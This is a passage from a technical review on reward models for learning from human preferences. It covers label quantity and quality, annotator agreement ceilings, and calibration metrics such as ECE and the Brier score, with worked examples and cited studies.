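Dataset sizes vary widely. In robotics, *PrefMoE* (2026) trains its reward models on 2,000 pairs of clips. For language models, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists public human-labeled datasets ranging from 28,264 examples (HelpSteer) to 355,456 (SHP, which comes from Reddit). The largest collections have millions of pairs, most of which people did not label individually.

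The clearest recent learning curve comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and scored the picks with the large model. The improvement over a random answer grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

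Their explanation is that picking a good answer resembles picking the largest of many draws from a bell curve. The largest of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 only about 3.9. More labels help find rarer answers, but those aren't much better. The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns, since $\log M$ fits the smallest model's curve almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), while $\sqrt M$ fits much worse (0.803). Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve therefore mostly measures the value of new prompts rather than of more pairs on the same prompt.

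In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using users' votes as labels. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss kept falling as a power law. On tests with a verifiable right answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily and the smallest didn't improve. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help at any model size.

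Progress is slow partly because models learn the easy patterns first. Very early in training, a model correctly predicted 82% of the choices in which users preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then barely changed, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so most of the data went into learning when users prefer shorter answers.

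In simulated control, additional labels can become less useful within a few dozen labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) varied the number of labels per batch on four robot-arm tasks, with a vision-language model as the annotator. Five labels per batch gave the worst results on every task, but there was little difference between 10, 20 and 40.

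### Quality or quantity

Random errors make every label less informative. If annotators flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their answers at random, the Fisher information of a near-tie is multiplied by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compensating for a 10% error rate therefore takes about 1.6 times as many labels, a 30% rate takes about 6 times as many, and a 40% rate takes 25 times as many.

Collecting many more comparisons can compensate for random errors, but not for systematic ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the largest public effort to raise data quality, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing pairs and kept 26 million. First, human annotators verified a smaller set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled similar pairs using the verified ones as examples. Over eight rounds, this process concentrated on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong.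 The resulting reward models then helped to filter tens of millions of further pairs without human involvement, so the 26 million pairs don't represent 26 million human judgments.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the starting model, whereas adding filtered pairs kept helping. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. How people labelled the pairs also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those who also had guidelines for each question, a search engine and other tools raised it from 71.0 to 74.2. The annotators' three sets of pairs differed by 0.6 points, which is more than the first gain of 0.4 points but much less than the second gain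 of 3.2.

Other, less controlled comparisons give similar results. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a small reward model performed better when trained on 20,000 carefully collected human annotations than on 240,000 labels from GPT. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so label quality may not fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and its accuracy on RewardBench was 84% with StackExchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora.

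Filtering out pairs whose labels disagree with a reward model may also remove minority preferences, not only mistakes, and benchmarks may not show this loss.

The same ambiguity affects estimates of label noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, an automatic tool flagged as suspicious 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness) and 48% in SHP. These figures combine errors with honest disagreement. In control tasks, human labels can be checked against the simulator's own reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that they contradicted it in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen. Either the annotators were close to guessing or they cared about something that the simulator's reward omits. In both cases, more labels of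 the same kind wouldn't recover that reward.

### Disagreement between annotators as a ceiling

Even a perfect reward model can't predict every label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that a fraction $p$ of the population prefers answer A and each label is a random draw from that population. The best possible forecast is the majority's choice, which matches a new label with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. Two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If 80% of people prefer A, the best forecast is right 80% of the time, but two annotators agree only 68% of the time. A reward model can therefore match an annotator's label more often than another annotator does.

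InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, the ceiling on accuracy would be about 84%. If instead they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the agreement rate would be the same but the ceiling would be 72.6%. Any other mixture with this agreement rate gives a ceiling between these two, so the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

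Agreement varies with the task and the annotators. The individual rankings that Zhao and colleagues' painting experts produced through comparisons correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92. For generated video, *SoliReward* (2025) cites one project in which agreement on a rating scale was barely above chance, and another in which annotators agreed about 89% of the time on yes-or-no checklists. Larger groups of annotators also tend to disagree more, as *PrefMoE* notes of its crowdsourced labels.

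A plateau in reward models' accuracy can easily look like the limit set by noisy votes, even when a better model is possible. On a test made of votes from Chatbot Arena, the eight earlier open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues list scored between 59% and 64%, but their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 77%.

The ceiling also limits measured accuracy, not what a reward model can learn. In one experiment by Aouad and colleagues, simulated noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, so a perfect reward model would have matched only 66.4% of them. More labels still led to better answer choices, because random errors partly cancel out. Testing against a majority vote raises the ceiling. If 84% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, the majority of five annotators will pick it about 97% of the time, at five times the cost per test pair.

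### Enough labels for what?

The number of comparisons needed depends on how the reward model is evaluated. Log-likelihood depends on every predicted probability, while ranking accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair gets the higher reward. Policy quality depends mostly on whether the best answers get the highest rewards. Zhao and Jun point out that a reward model can identify the best of three answers and still rank the other two in the wrong order. This error lowers ranking accuracy but doesn't affect a policy that always picks the best answer.

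*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows how far accuracy and margin can diverge. Swapping the winner and loser in a random 10% of HH-RLHF's pairs before training lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping about 16% halved the average margin of one reward model, and swapping about 33% halved that of another. This is consistent with the formula for the choice probability. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the observed share to 62%. The preferred answer still ranks first, but the margin falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Accuracy was similarly resilient in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered it from 84% to 76% on RewardBench.

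The number of comparisons needed can differ by more than a factor of ten depending on the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues used their largest reward model to pick the best of 256 answers, scores on Alpaca Eval peaked after 0.6 million training pairs, while scores on Arena Hard kept improving until 10 million. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but Arena Hard's instructions ask for concise answers, and Alpaca Eval tends to favour long ones. With more training, the reward model increasingly favoured short answers, which raised its Arena Hard scores and lowered its Alpaca Eval scores.

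A similar gap appears between reward models and policies. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the benchmark scores they reached with the full dataset, but 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs were enough to train good policies directly. Randomly chosen pairs worked well for reward modelling, which suggests that variety matters more there than a large quality difference between the two answers.

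Extra information about each pair can also reduce the number needed. *ResponseRank* used agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was, and matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so 30% fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean 30% fewer labels.

### Starting from a pretrained representation

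Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed because the reward model no longer has to learn the features. In terms of the bound, it leaves fewer directions to estimate. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations with 500 labels, then used it to label the rest of the data. Policies trained on these automatic labels did about as well as policies trained on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The gains began after about 100 labels.

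Pretraining on other people's preferences also helps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on human preference datasets, with and without first training them on forum votes. With 7,000 comparisons, forum training raised accuracy at telling right from wrong solutions on one mathematics test from 70% to 77%. A model without forum training reached 73% when fine-tuned on a different dataset of 100,000 comparisons. With 800,000 comparisons, the gain from forum training was smaller, from 79% to 83%. Forum training reduced the need for new labels, but it used 15 million pairs of votes that forum users had already provided for free.

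*GoalLadder* (2025) learns an embedding from everything the robot observes, without labels, and defines the reward as closeness to a goal in that embedding. PEBBLE, an earlier method that fits a reward model to comparisons, needed about 15,000 labels on average to match GoalLadder on robot-arm tasks. Those labels came from the simulator's true reward and contained no human error, so PEBBLE would probably have needed more labels from human annotators.

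## How do calibration error and the Brier score judge a reward model?

A direct test of a reward model compares its predictions with human choices held out of training. Suppose engineers set aside 100 comparisons, with one label each. In 60 of them, the model gives its higher-scoring option a 90% chance of being chosen, and labelers chose that option 48 times. In the other 40, it gives its higher-scoring option a 60% chance, and labelers chose that option 24 times. The 60% predictions matched the actual rate, but the 90% predictions were overconfident, since labelers chose those options only 80% of the time.

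The simplest measure is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the person preferred the higher-scoring option. Here it is 72 out of 100. *RewardUQ* calls this the win rate and counts a tie in the scores as a mistake. A correct prediction counts the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

Log-likelihood, which training maximises, does depend on the predicted probabilities. The average negative log-likelihood, or log loss, over the 100 comparisons is 0.596, compared with 0.693 for a model that predicts 50% every time. Log loss has no upper limit. When the model is confident and wrong, the loss roughly equals the margin, so one mislabelled pair with a margin of 30 adds as much loss as about 43 predictions of 50%.

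### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins of similar values and measures the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\right|$$

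Here $n_m$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average prediction and $\bar y_m$ is the share of those predictions that came true. In the example, the 90% bin holds 60% of the comparisons and has a gap of 0.1 between $\bar p_m$ and $\bar y_m$, while the 60% bin has no gap. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed frequency against its average prediction. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.8). Every comparison implies a prediction about the lower-scoring option, which adds mirror-image points at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2). According to *RewardUQ*, overconfidence makes the resulting curve flatter than the diagonal, and underconfidence gives it an S shape.

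ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits it into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.06 and 0 in this example.

A more serious weakness of ECE is that it can be 0 for a useless model. If a model predicts 50% for every comparison, its ECE is 0, because one of the two options always wins and so exactly half of all the options win. This can happen in practice. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) added increasing amounts of noise to the labels used to train a reward model, and the model's calibration error fell. As the noise approached 50%, so did the predictions, which were then well calibrated but didn't show which option was better.

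### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the squared distance between each prediction and what happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the option won and 0 if it lost. A 90% prediction has a squared error of 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 60% prediction has a squared error of 0.16 or 0.36. The average for the example is (48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36)/100 = 0.198. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Some authors, including Resin (2026) in *Calibration in Context*, add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the two scores to 0.396 and 0.5.

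The table compares the example with four other ways of predicting the same 100 comparisons. The first four models rank every pair in the same order and differ only in their probabilities.

| Predictions for the higher-scoring option | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 pairs, 60% for 40 pairs | 72% | 0.596 | 0.06 | 0.198 |
| 80% for the same 60 pairs, 60% for the other 40 | 72% | 0.569 | 0 | 0.192 |
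| 72% for every pair | 72% | 0.593 | 0 | 0.202 |
| 99% for every pair | 72% | 1.297 | 0.27 | 0.275 |
| 50% for every pair, ties broken at random | 50% on average | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 |

The model that always predicts 72% has a lower ECE than the original but a higher Brier score, because its predictions no longer separate the easier pairs from the harder ones. The model that always predicts 99% ranks as well as the original, but its Brier score is worse than that of a model with no information. ECE and the Brier score can also rank real reward models differently. On a simulated walking task, the method of Zhou and Biyik had the lowest ECE of the five they tested, but an ensemble had a lower Brier score.

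### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives a forecaster the best possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier score and the logarithmic score as strictly proper. Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), he already noted that forecasters could not "game" it.

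The proof takes one line. If people choose option A with probability $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. If the true probability is 80%, a prediction of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, a prediction of 90% has 0.17 and a prediction of 100% has 0.20.

If the Brier score didn't square the error, a model trained or selected on it would learn to exaggerate. When the true probability is 80%, the expected absolute difference between prediction and outcome is 0.32 for a prediction of 80% but only 0.20 for a prediction of 100%. Ranking accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every prediction above 50% does equally well when the true probability is 80%. ECE isn't a scoring rule in this sense, since it can't score a single prediction, and both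 the true probabilities and uninformative predictions can minimize it.

Every strictly proper score is optimized by the same predictions, but two such scores can rank imperfect predictions differently. In the table, the original model does better than the constant 72% prediction on the Brier score (0.198 against 0.202) but worse on log loss (0.596 against 0.593), because log loss gives more weight to the model's 12 mistakes at 90% confidence.

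### Calibration, resolution and outcome variance

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell comparisons apart. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes the result for events with two outcomes as

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

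Each group $k$ contains the $n_k$ predictions with the same value $p_k$. The share of these that came true is $\bar y_k$, and the share of all predictions that came true is $\bar y$.

Suppose the analyst enters each of the 100 comparisons twice, once for each option, giving 200 predictions in four groups. The groups predicted at 90% and 10% are each off by 0.1, and those predicted at 60% and 40% are exact, so the calibration term is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. The overall frequency is 50%, so the outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The observed frequencies of 80% and 20% are 0.3 away from the overall frequency, and those of 60% and 40% are 0.1 away, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.058. The Brier score is then 0.006 − 0.058 + 0.25 = 0.198, as before.

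The calibration term is how much the score would fall if the model replaced each prediction with the observed frequency of its group. Changing 90% to 80% lowers the score from 0.198 to 0.192. Unlike ECE, this term squares the gaps, so it gives more weight to a few large errors than to many small ones. An ECE of 0.06 could mean that every prediction is off by 0.06, which gives a calibration term of 0.0036, or that one prediction in ten is off by 0.6, which gives 0.036.

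Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the average. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, which here means a Brier score below 0.25. The model that always predicts 99% fails this test because its calibration term is 0.073 and its resolution is only 0.048.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that in weather forecasting, the outcome variance shows how hard the forecasting problem is in general. When comparisons are counted in both orders, this variance is always 0.25, so it doesn't show whether the pairs are easy or hard. If the analyst counts each comparison once, from the side of the higher-scoring option, the same score splits into 0.006 (calibration) − 0.010 (resolution) + 0.202 (outcome variance). The calibration term is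 unchanged. Resolution is much smaller because it is now measured against a model that picks the same winners and always predicts 72%, instead of one that predicts 50%. Resolution figures are therefore comparable only between studies that count pairs in the same way.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that strictly proper scores in general can be split this way, including for events with more than two outcomes. For log loss, *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the corresponding terms, which replace squared distances with Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. In the example, the terms give a log loss of 0.027 − 0.124 + 0.693 = 0.596.

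Temperature scaling recalibrates a model by dividing every margin by the same number. This keeps the groups intact, so it can change only the calibration term, and it can't always bring that term to zero. In the example, dividing the margins by 1.59 corrects the 90% predictions to 80% but also turns the accurate 60% predictions into 56%.

Other methods can lower the calibration term but reduce resolution and accuracy. Resin re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that an earlier paper had recommended for its low calibration error. The method sorts the predicted probabilities for each class into bins and replaces them with how often that class occurred in the bin. On CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of image, it cut the calibration term to a seventh of its original value. But merging different predictions into one bin reduced resolution so much that the Brier score more than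 doubled, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. The earlier paper had reported neither the Brier score nor accuracy.

### Counting each pair in both orders

Whether "the first answer wins" depends on how the dataset orders each pair, and preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first. If the analyst scores the model's predicted probability that the first answer wins, every outcome is 1, so the observed frequency is 1 in every bin. ECE then equals 1 minus the mean prediction, regardless of how well calibrated the model is.

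In the example, the model gave the eventual winner a probability of 90% in 48 comparisons, 10% in 12, 60% in 24 and 40% in 16. The mean of these probabilities is 0.652, so this naive ECE is 0.348 instead of 0.06. It also rises when calibration improves. Correcting the overconfident 90% predictions to 80% raises it to 0.384, while pushing them up to 99% lowers it to 0.316. An engineer who used the naive ECE to choose a temperature would make the model more overconfident.

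This problem doesn't affect the total Brier score, because $(p-1)^2$ for the winner equals $((1-p)-0)^2$ for the loser. It does affect the score's decomposition, because if every outcome is 1, the outcome variance and the resolution are both zero, and the whole 0.198 looks like miscalibration.

One remedy is to enter each comparison twice, once in each order and with opposite labels, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* recommends and *RewardUQ* does. The other is to fold each pair, which means recording only the probability the model gives to the option it rates higher (its confidence) and whether that option won. *DecisionRank* (2026), which trains models to rank search results, computes ECE this way for pairs of documents. The two methods give the same ECE when their bins match, for example with ten equal bins from 0 to 1 on the doubled data and five equal bins from 0.5 to 1 on the folded data.

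With an odd number of bins, ECE on the doubled data misses any miscalibration in the middle bin. That bin is centred on 50%, and every comparison in it appears once as $p$ and once as $1-p$, with opposite outcomes. Its average prediction and observed frequency are therefore both exactly 50%, so its gap is always zero. With five bins, the middle one runs from 40% to 60%, so a model could predict 58% for pairs that people decide the same way nine times out of ten without adding to its ECE. With a single bin, every model has an ECE of zero. An even number of bins, or folding, avoids this problem.

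Including a second copy of each comparison also adds no evidence, so margins of error should be based on 100 comparisons, not 200. If an analyst fits a correction on one part of the data and tests it on another, both copies of a comparison must go into the same part. Otherwise, the test will include labels that were used to fit the correction.

### Bins, sample size and bias

A model's ECE changes with the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors. If a model predicts 70% for half of the pairs in a bin and 90% for the other half, and the true probability is 80% throughout, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. If the two halves were in separate bins, the gap would be 0.1 in each.

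Narrow bins add spurious error to ECE, because the observed frequency in a bin with few comparisons differs from the true probability by chance, and the absolute value stops positive and negative deviations from cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 200 predictions spread evenly between 50% and 100%, its ECE will average about 0.05 with five bins of 40 comparisons and about 0.16 with 50 bins of four. With 2,000 comparisons and five bins, the average drops to about 0.016. With one comparison per bin, ECE is the average distance between prediction and outcome, which is 0.348 in the worked example, the same value that listing the winner first produces.

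Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins of equal width. ECE was consistently large, even though the true calibration error was zero. They found that ECE can err in either direction, that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives that the best number of bins is proportional to the cube root of the number of test examples. The bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data and twice as many bins.

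Small differences in ECE are hard to interpret. If two reward models score 0.04 and 0.05 on a few hundred comparisons, noise alone could produce both figures. The Brier score is an average over comparisons, so it needs no bins and doesn't have ECE's bias, although estimates of its calibration and resolution terms do.

Several estimators improve on the standard ECE. Roelofs and colleagues found that the estimate is less biased when bins hold equal numbers of examples than when they have equal width. They recommend two estimators. The first estimates how much sampling noise adds to each bin's gap and subtracts it, which works best when the model is well calibrated. The second increases the number of bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next, and it works better for miscalibrated models. Across ten image classifiers, selecting a recalibration method by the standard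 ECE gave the same choice as a more careful estimate of the true error in three cases, while selecting by the second estimator did so in seven.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* removes the need to choose bins by hand. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the prediction rises. The algorithm starts with every prediction in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the observed frequency drops from one to the next. The remaining bins are used both to draw a reliability diagram and to split the Brier score into components.

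Isotonic regression still fits the curve and measures the gaps on the same labels, which tends to exaggerate miscalibration. Berta and colleagues instead divide the test data into five parts, fit a correction to the predictions on four, and measure how much it improves the score on the fifth. The improvement in Brier score estimates the calibration term, and the improvement in a modified score estimates the absolute error that ECE is meant to measure. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so on average the method does not overstate the true error.

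To test this, they took the predictions of 176 real classifiers and simulated new labels, so they knew each classifier's true calibration error. Most methods that fit and measured on the same labels overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of their method. Their method tended to underestimate instead, with a typical estimate of 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in a very simple setting. The classifiers used tabular data rather than preferences, but the statistical problem is the same with folded pairs.

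Guaranteeing a calibration error to within a given margin takes far more data than estimating it. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million examples to certify a calibration error to within about 0.02, and describes its method as the best available for its setting. Few preference datasets are that large, and only a fraction of each is used for testing.

### What one label per pair can reveal

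A single label can't show whether 80% was the right prediction for a pair, since the label is either 0 or 1. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and grouping can hide individual errors. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. Two kinds of day both get a 30% chance of rain, but it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If both kinds are equally common, it rains on 30% of the days overall, so the forecast is calibrated even though it is off by 10 percentage points for each kind of day.

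The same can happen with the 40 comparisons predicted at 60%. Perhaps each one is a 60/40 split, or perhaps everyone chooses the option the model prefers in 20 of them and only 20% of people choose it in the other 20. Both cases would produce about 24 wins out of 40, the same ECE and the same Brier score of 0.24 for this group. No model could do better in the first case, but in the second, a model that predicted 100% for the first 20 comparisons and 20% for the others would score 0.08.

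*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a finer decomposition, by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, that separates these two possibilities. Grouping loss comes from giving the same prediction to comparisons with different true probabilities, and irreducible loss comes from the randomness of the choices. The 0.24 is all irreducible loss in the first case, but consists of 0.16 grouping loss and 0.08 irreducible loss in the second. This resembles the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, except that more labels remove grouping loss only if the model can learn the difference between the pairs.

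With one label per pair, an analyst can show that grouping loss exists by finding a second model with a better Brier score. If no better model turns up, the analyst can't tell from those labels whether one is possible. A second label on each pair, from an independent annotator, makes this possible to tell, because the lowest achievable Brier score is half the probability that two annotators disagree. If a share $q$ of people prefer option A, that lowest score is $q(1-q)$. Two independent annotators would agree on 52% of the pairs in the first case and 84% in the second.

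InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a floor of about 0.137 on the Brier score. Unlike the ceiling on accuracy, this floor doesn't depend on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Predicting 50% for every pair scores 0.25, so even a perfect reward model could lower the score by only about 0.11 on these labels. The calculation assumes that both annotators come from the same population and that the reward model's input doesn't identify the annotator.

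Labels also include people's mistakes, and a proper score rewards a model for predicting the labels, mistakes included. Random mistakes pull the share of labels favouring each option towards 50%, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to the labels and still understate how strongly people prefer one option.

Repetition is easier when no person has to answer, as with process reward models, which estimate the chance that a half-finished solution will lead to a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) have a language model complete the same half-finished solution many times and use the share of successes to approximate the true probability. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) computes the Brier score against such success rates instead of single outcomes, which removes most of the noise. If the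 true probability is 80%, a prediction of 80% has an expected score of 0.16 against one outcome and 0.016 against the average of ten, so Brier scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

For human preferences, the equivalent is to ask many annotators about the same pair. If annotators split 80/20 on a pair, ten labels still estimate that split with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 test labels, labeling 1,000 different pairs once gives the best estimate of average calibration. Labeling 500 pairs twice also gives an estimate of the irreducible loss, and labeling 100 pairs ten times begins to show which individual predictions are wrong.

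## How well calibrated are learned reward models?

Published calibration errors for reward models range from under 1% to 27%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the test data and in what the researchers counted as a correct prediction.

Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in this benchmark has four candidate answers, one of which is correct. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities that sum to one, pooled these across prompts and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest in the categories that test safety and the ability to spot off-topic answers, and weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness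 in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

Part of this link is arithmetic. If a model always gives its top answer a 97% chance and the other three 1% each, its ECE is half the gap between 97% and its accuracy. The ECE is then 0.135 for a model that picks the correct answer 70% of the time and 0.035 for one that does so 90% of the time. Among overconfident models with the same confidence, the more accurate ones therefore automatically have the lower ECE. The halving comes from pooling all four answers, so these figures aren't comparable with an ECE for pairs.

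The formula printed in the paper divides each answer's score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley–Terry scores are on a logarithmic scale and need exponentiating first. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the printed formula gives the best answer 40%, while the Bradley–Terry model's extension to four options gives it 64%. If the computation followed the printed formula, the results don't describe the probabilities these models learned.

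### A distribution of ratings instead of one score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 26.7% to 5.2% on the original RewardBench. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to those digits. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. An extra training step uses labels on individual answers to push the probability towards ratings of 7–9 for "good", 4–6 for "normal" and 1–3 for "bad".

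The ECE in this experiment measures calibration on those three quality levels, not on choices between pairs. The researchers grouped the ratings into levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The result therefore doesn't show whether answers predicted to be preferred 80% of the time actually are. The comparison also favours the extra training step, which uses the same kind of label. The paper identifies the baseline only as Qwen-2.5-32B, the name of a general language model, so the 26.7% may not be the error of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

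Accuracy on this test rose from 69.6% for the baseline to 81.0% for the ordinal model and 90.9% after the extra step, while ECE fell from 26.7% to 10.6% and then 5.2%. If each model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 96%, 92% and 96%. The final model would then be about as confident as the baseline, and its ECE would be lower because it is right more often. In ordinary pairwise tests on RewardBench, the extra step lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%.

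### Tests on people's choices

Calibration can be very good when the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

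Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models of several sizes on a mixture of five preference datasets and tested them on Anthropic's data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an openly available reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. They first used the same kind of data, then translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Both groups used ten bins to measure calibration.

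| Reward model | Test pairs | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters (Zeng and colleagues) | Helpful and harmless answers | 64.8% | 1.8% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Same | 66.6% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | Same | 72.4% | 2.8% |
| DeBERTa (LeVine and colleagues) | English posts, English summaries | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| DeBERTa | Translated posts, English summaries | 70.3% | 10.8% |
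| DeBERTa | English posts, translated summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| DeBERTa | Both translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

These results show no clear effect of model size. The largest model in the table has the highest ECE of the three that Zeng and colleagues trained, but it also belongs to a different model family. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model was slightly better calibrated than the 7-billion-parameter one. Differences this small may be due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 1.6% on 2,000 pairs with five bins.

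Mixing datasets had a clearer effect. Models trained on the mixture were about as accurate as models trained on a single dataset, but typically worse calibrated. Annotators in different projects follow different instructions and have different tastes, so the same margin can correspond to different shares of the vote.

The translation experiment shows how overconfidence arises on unfamiliar text. If the DeBERTa model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell only from about 87% on the English pairs to about 86% with translated summaries, while its accuracy fell by almost seven percentage points. With translated posts, confidence fell more than accuracy, so calibration improved.

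LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced varying numbers of random words in the summaries. With small changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, but with heavy changes confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. They point out, though, that people's original choices may no longer apply to scrambled text. The practical danger is text that differs from the training data, but not enough to make the model much less confident. The answers of a policy partway through training may well fit this description.

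On simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF was one of the two best calibrated of five methods. In their data, however, the preferred clip comes second in every pair, so the problem of one-sided outcomes may affect the comparison.

### Length and style can hide inside a good average

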